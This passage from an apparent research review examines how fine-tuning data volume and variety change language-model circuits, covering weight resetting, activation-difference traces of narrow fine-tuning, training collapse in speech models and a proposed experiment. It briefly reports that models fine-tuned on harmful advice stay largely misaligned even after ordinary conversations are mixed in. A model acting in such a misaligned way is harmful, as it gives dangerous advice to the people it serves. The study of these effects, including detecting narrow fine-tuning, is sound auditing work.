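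| Never | 55.3% | 45.0% | 59.8% | 55.4% |
| Up to 25% of the time | 58.0% | 52.4% | 59.8% | 58.3% |
| 25% to 50% | 59.3% | 58.8% | 60.4% | 62.2% |
| 50% to 75% | 59.1% | 57.7% | 59.9% | 60.0% |
| Over 75% | 54.0% | 55.2% | 54.7% | 58.7% |

More data did serious harm only when the base model knew the facts poorly, and it helped slightly when the base model knew them best. The model also learned little from the harmful training. After one pass over 1,920 facts the base model had never known, it could answer only 17% of the questions it had just trained on.

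The experiment can't separate the effect of more examples from the effect of more updates. Each run made one pass with eight examples per update, so 240 examples gave 30 updates and 1,920 examples gave 240 updates. Training for eight passes over the smaller set would also take 240 updates. If the resulting model did as badly as the one trained on 1,920 examples, the number of distinct facts would not be the cause.

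### Undoing the updates

To choose which weights to reset, Ye and colleagues ranked them by relative change. For a weight that starts at $p$ and ends at $s$, this is

$$r = \frac{|s - p|}{|p|}$$

Resetting the top 20% of weights undid about 92% of the total relative change. In the models trained on 1,920 examples, the reset raised accuracy in all five groups, including by 9.9 points for the never-known facts. Ye and colleagues conclude that up to 90% of the updates are unnecessary or harmful.

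That overstates the result, because relative change gives very small weights a lot of influence. A weight that goes from 0.0001 to 0.0002 has changed by 100%, while one that goes from 0.1 to 0.101 has changed by 1%, even though its absolute change is ten times larger. Adam tends to move weights by similar amounts whatever their size, so the ranking probably selects mainly weights that started near zero. Resetting these may undo most of the relative change but much less of the absolute change.

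The remaining change is also essential. When Ye and colleagues reset 60% of the weights, which undid about 99% of the relative change, accuracy fell below 4% in every model. The base model could complete many of these facts, so the partly reset model probably still had the knowledge but may have lost the ability to answer in the question format that fine-tuning had taught it.

Resetting shows that the models learned something useful from the larger training set. After the best amount of resetting, the models trained on 1,920 examples did better than those trained on 240 in the three best-known groups, though by only 0.1 points in one of them. The best amount was chosen using the test questions, which favours both training sets. The extra data therefore seems to have caused both useful and harmful changes, and the harmful ones outweighed the useful ones when the facts were unfamiliar.

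Ye and colleagues didn't search for circuits, so the harmful changes could be damage to the old recall mechanism, interference from a new one, or a bias in the final answer. They compared the fine-tuned models' output probabilities with the base model's on well-known facts. The difference shrank as the training data increased from 60 to 240 examples, then grew again with more data, most of all in models trained on poorly known facts.

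### Traces of a narrow dataset

All of these models trained on a single kind of question. Models trained on one narrow subject can help show how much the variety of the data matters. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) examines 33 such models, made from seven base or chat models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Some had learned false facts from invented documents, for example about baking cakes. Others had trained on harmful advice, on a word-guessing game, or on number sequences that gave the model a preference for cats.

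The traces show up even on unrelated text. Minder and colleagues ran each model and the version it started from on 10,000 random texts, subtracted the activations at the middle layer, and averaged the differences separately for each of the first five tokens. They then interpreted the average difference in two main ways:

- **Patchscope.** They inserted the difference into a prompt that makes a model repeat a word, and read off the words the model predicted. For the cake model, the top word was "Culinary".
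- **Steering.** They added the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered ordinary requests. Asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the cake model began a text on the science of baking.

Depending on the type of model, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the training subject. GPT-5 identified the general subject or aim of the training for 91% of the models when it had these results and could ask the models five questions. Without the results, but with 50 questions, it did so for 39%.

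Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting. Every training document is about the same subject, so a model can lower its loss by leaning towards that subject all the time. To test this, they replaced only the part of the fine-tuned activation that lies along the average difference $\bar\delta$:

$$\tilde h = P h^{\text{base}} + (I - P) h^{\text{tuned}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar\delta \bar\delta^\top}{\|\bar\delta\|^2}$$

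If the base activation is $(1, 3)$, the tuned one is $(4, 5)$ and $\bar\delta$ points along the first axis, replacing the tuned activation's component along $\bar\delta$ with the base one gives $(1, 5)$. This replacement made all three tested models worse at predicting the training documents, while the same replacement along the difference between two random chat activations had an effect close to zero in most cases. On general web text, replacing the component along $\bar\delta$ improved the Qwen and Llama models' predictions and made the Gemma model's slightly worse, by about as much as the random directions did.

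The constant lean towards the subject therefore helps on the training data and, in two of the three models, hurts elsewhere. This fits the overfitting explanation, but it differs from the familiar kind of overfitting, in which a model memorises individual examples because it has too few of them. More documents about cake would reduce that memorisation, but they would not train the model to stop leaning towards cake.

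### More data, weaker traces

The effect of dataset size fits this account. In Qwen3-1.7B, training on fewer documents weakened the traces of two false facts, though the model also believed the facts less. Adding unrelated text also weakened the traces, even though it made the dataset larger. Minder and colleagues kept 40,000 documents about a false fact and added up to 80,000 pieces of ordinary web text. Adding only 4,000 pieces weakened the traces considerably. With 40,000, GPT-5 could no longer reliably identify the documents' subject from the traces.

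To see why mixing could work, suppose, with invented numbers, that a constant shift towards cake lowers the loss by 0.2 on each cake document and raises it by 0.1 on each web page. In a dataset of cake documents alone, the shift lowers the average loss by 0.2, and distinguishing between types of text would lower it no further. With equal numbers of cake documents and web pages, the constant shift lowers the average loss by only $(0.2 - 0.1)/2 = 0.05$. A shift that acts only on cake documents would lower it by $0.2/2 = 0.1$, so training now favours a shift that depends on the type of text.

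Variety in the training data affects when the model uses what it has learned. Depending on what else is in the dataset, the same number of documents can produce a change that is always active or one that is active only for some inputs. In Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest amount of web text almost completely removed the trace, but it also weakened the model's belief in the false fact.

However, a trace can weaken without the behaviour weakening much. When Minder and colleagues mixed ordinary conversations into the harmful-advice data, the traces weakened but most of the misalignment remained.

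In three pairs of base and chat models, the method found no clear trace of chat tuning, which covers a wide range of subjects. Minder and colleagues warn that narrowly trained models may therefore be poor stand-ins for ordinary chat models. Chat tuning could still change many circuits a great deal without leaving a trace, because averaging over thousands of texts only detects changes that are similar for all of them. If fine-tuning adds 1 to an activation on half the texts and subtracts 1 on the other half, the average difference is 0.

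### Collapse and repair during training

Even within a single run, a model doesn't always move steadily away from its base. In *Collapse, Repair, and Drift*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) followed three speech-recognition models while training their language-model layers on 250,000 recordings in five Chinese dialects. Each run made one pass through the data in 391 updates of 640 recordings. They measured the character error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added characters divided by the number of characters in the correct text, and can exceed 100%.

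At a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, all three models collapsed within the first few updates. After three updates, or 1,920 recordings, Qwen3-ASR output repetitions of "today" and "only" for some dialect recordings. Qwen3-ASR and FireRed-LLM then recovered quickly and learned the dialects, but MiMo-Audio never recovered. At $10^{-5}$, FireRed-LLM improved smoothly from the start, and the other two had only a mild setback. At $10^{-3}$, all three failed permanently.

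The evaluation loss gave little indication of how severe the collapse was, probably because it measures how well the model predicts each character after the correct preceding text. When transcribing a recording, the model has to continue from its own text, including any mistakes.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues built hybrids by joining the first layers of the base model to the later layers of a partly trained one, and vice versa, at every possible boundary. Near the worst point of a collapse, many hybrids transcribed badly, so the two sets of layers no longer worked well together. By the tenth update, the two sets were generally more compatible. The layers responsible for the mismatch differed between models and shifted during recovery.

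A circuit search could therefore find a larger difference from the base model after three updates than after ten, even though ten updates use more than three times as much data. A study that compares a small training set with a large one at the end of each run may measure the first model during a collapse and the second after it has recovered.

At $10^{-4}$, both models that recovered were still worse at Mandarin than before training. To test whether the collapse had caused this, Wang, Zhou and colleagues trained second copies that avoided its sharp early errors. Each copy stayed unchanged for the first ten updates, then received the original run's optimiser state and an eighth of that run's weight changes. The copy's own updates gradually replaced these changes, and normal training resumed after about 60 more updates. The copies' Mandarin still deteriorated, so the slower damage can occur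 without the collapse.

The study varied the learning rate rather than the data volume, and the numbers of examples and updates rose together within each run. Most runs also started at the full learning rate. A short warm-up greatly reduced the collapse in FireRed-LLM at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, but only delayed and reduced it in Qwen3-ASR. Collapses this severe may be uncommon in gentler fine-tuning, but they are a good reason to examine several checkpoints in any study of data volume.

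### Comparing the circuit studies by size

The circuit studies used training sets of very different sizes. The table counts only examples of the behaviour whose circuit the researchers examined.

| Study | Examples of that behaviour | Base model's performance | What happened to the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prakash and colleagues (Goat) | None | 66% correct | Old heads alone gave 89% of the new accuracy |
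| Gupta and Gupta (SFT) | About 1,200 | Followed the prompt in 56% of clear cases | At least seven of the top eight heads stayed the same |
| Wang, Hu and colleagues | 1,600 to 4,000 | 10% to 47% correct | Edges changed two to three times as fast as nodes in three tasks |
| Chhabra and colleagues | 6,360 | Nearly always ranked the right name first | Old heads did nearly all the work after 100 passes |

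The table shows no pattern of small training sets preserving circuits and large ones replacing them, which we would expect if volume alone decided whether a circuit survived. The largest set mostly strengthened existing heads. Vicuna and Goat were probably fine-tuned on many more examples than Pythia, because other teams built Vicuna as a general chat model and Goat as an arithmetic model. If so, the survival of Llama's box circuit in both is further evidence that volume is not the only cause.

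The comparison with Goat is weak, though, because none of its training examples involved boxes. Its dataset could be a thousand times larger than the one used to fine-tune Pythia and still provide less training on the behaviour being studied. The studies also differ in model size, starting accuracy and how they measured change. If Wang, Hu and colleagues had tested whether the base model's heads still worked after fine-tuning, as Prakash and colleagues did, the arithmetic circuits might also have counted as preserved.

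Chhabra and colleagues come closer to a controlled test because they trained for more passes over the same sentences. But their result can't show the effect of adding new ones.

No published study seems to have repeated the search for the same circuit across a range of training-set sizes while keeping the number of updates fixed. The closest result is from *Navigating by Old Maps*, where a 200-fold increase in data barely changed the circuit distance on the indirect-object task. But that comparison covers only two sizes and one simple task, so we don't know whether the same is true of arithmetic, or whether the circuit changed and changed back at sizes in between.

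### The missing experiment

A direct test could use Pythia-1.4B and two tasks: sums up to 300, which the model initially gets right 18% of the time, and a task it already does well, such as copying a repeated sequence. The training sets would contain 100, 400, 1,600, 6,400 and 25,600 distinct examples, with 32 per update. All runs should have the same short warm-up and then a constant learning rate, so that stopping early doesn't also change the schedule.

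Each run would last 3,200 updates, and the researchers would look for the circuit at four points in each run. The table shows how many times the model has trained on each example by each point. A dash means it hasn't yet trained on the whole set.

| Distinct examples | 50 updates | 200 updates | 800 updates | 3,200 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
| 400 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
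| 1,600 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| 6,400 | – | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| 25,600 | – | – | 1 | 4 |

Moving down a column increases only the number of examples, and moving right along a row increases only the number of updates. Moving diagonally down and to the right increases both and keeps repetition constant, as when researchers enlarge a dataset without changing the number of passes. Each step is a fourfold increase, which makes effect sizes easy to compare.

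At every size, the researchers should draw at least five separate samples of examples and give each run its own random seed. With two tasks, that makes 50 runs. They should also save checkpoints during the first ten updates, in case of an early collapse.

The main measurement would be how much less the base and tuned circuits overlap than two circuits from the same model do, with a separate baseline for each model. Comparing models trained on different samples of the same size would also show how much of the change depends on the particular examples. The possible causes then predict different patterns in how far the circuit moves from the base model's:

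| Main cause of change | More examples, same updates | More updates, same examples | More of both, same repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct examples | Grows | Stays flat | Grows |
| Updates | Stays flat | Grows | Grows |
| Repetition | Shrinks | Grows | Stays flat |

If the model's starting competence at a task matters most, the circuit for sums should change more than the copying circuit at every training set size. If volume matters only for unfamiliar tasks, as Ye and colleagues mostly found for unfamiliar facts, the change should grow with the amount of training data for sums but stay flat for copying.

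Testing the effect of variety requires an extra run, with 1,600 sums and 4,800 unrelated texts. After 3,200 updates, this model would match the one trained on 6,400 sums in both the number of updates and how often it has seen each example. It could also be compared with the model trained on 1,600 sums alone, which has seen each sum the same 16 times after 800 updates. If the mixed run changes the circuit less than both other runs do, the unrelated texts are probably limiting the change. The researchers should also test whether the circuit becomes active on text without sums, because narrow data might leave the circuit's parts unchanged and only make the model use it too often.

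Accuracy will differ between runs, and a model trained on 25,600 sums may have a different circuit simply because it is better at arithmetic. The researchers should therefore also compare checkpoints with equal accuracy on new sums, even if they come from different points in training. A model trained on 100 sums may memorise the answers and never reach the accuracy of the larger runs, and its circuit would then recall sums rather than calculate them.

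Researchers should test whether the edges added by training matter by blocking them in each tuned model. If larger datasets build new mechanisms, blocking these edges should remove a growing share of the improvement as the number of examples rises. If the edges change but blocking them removes little of the improvement, the extra data has mostly changed which connections score highest.
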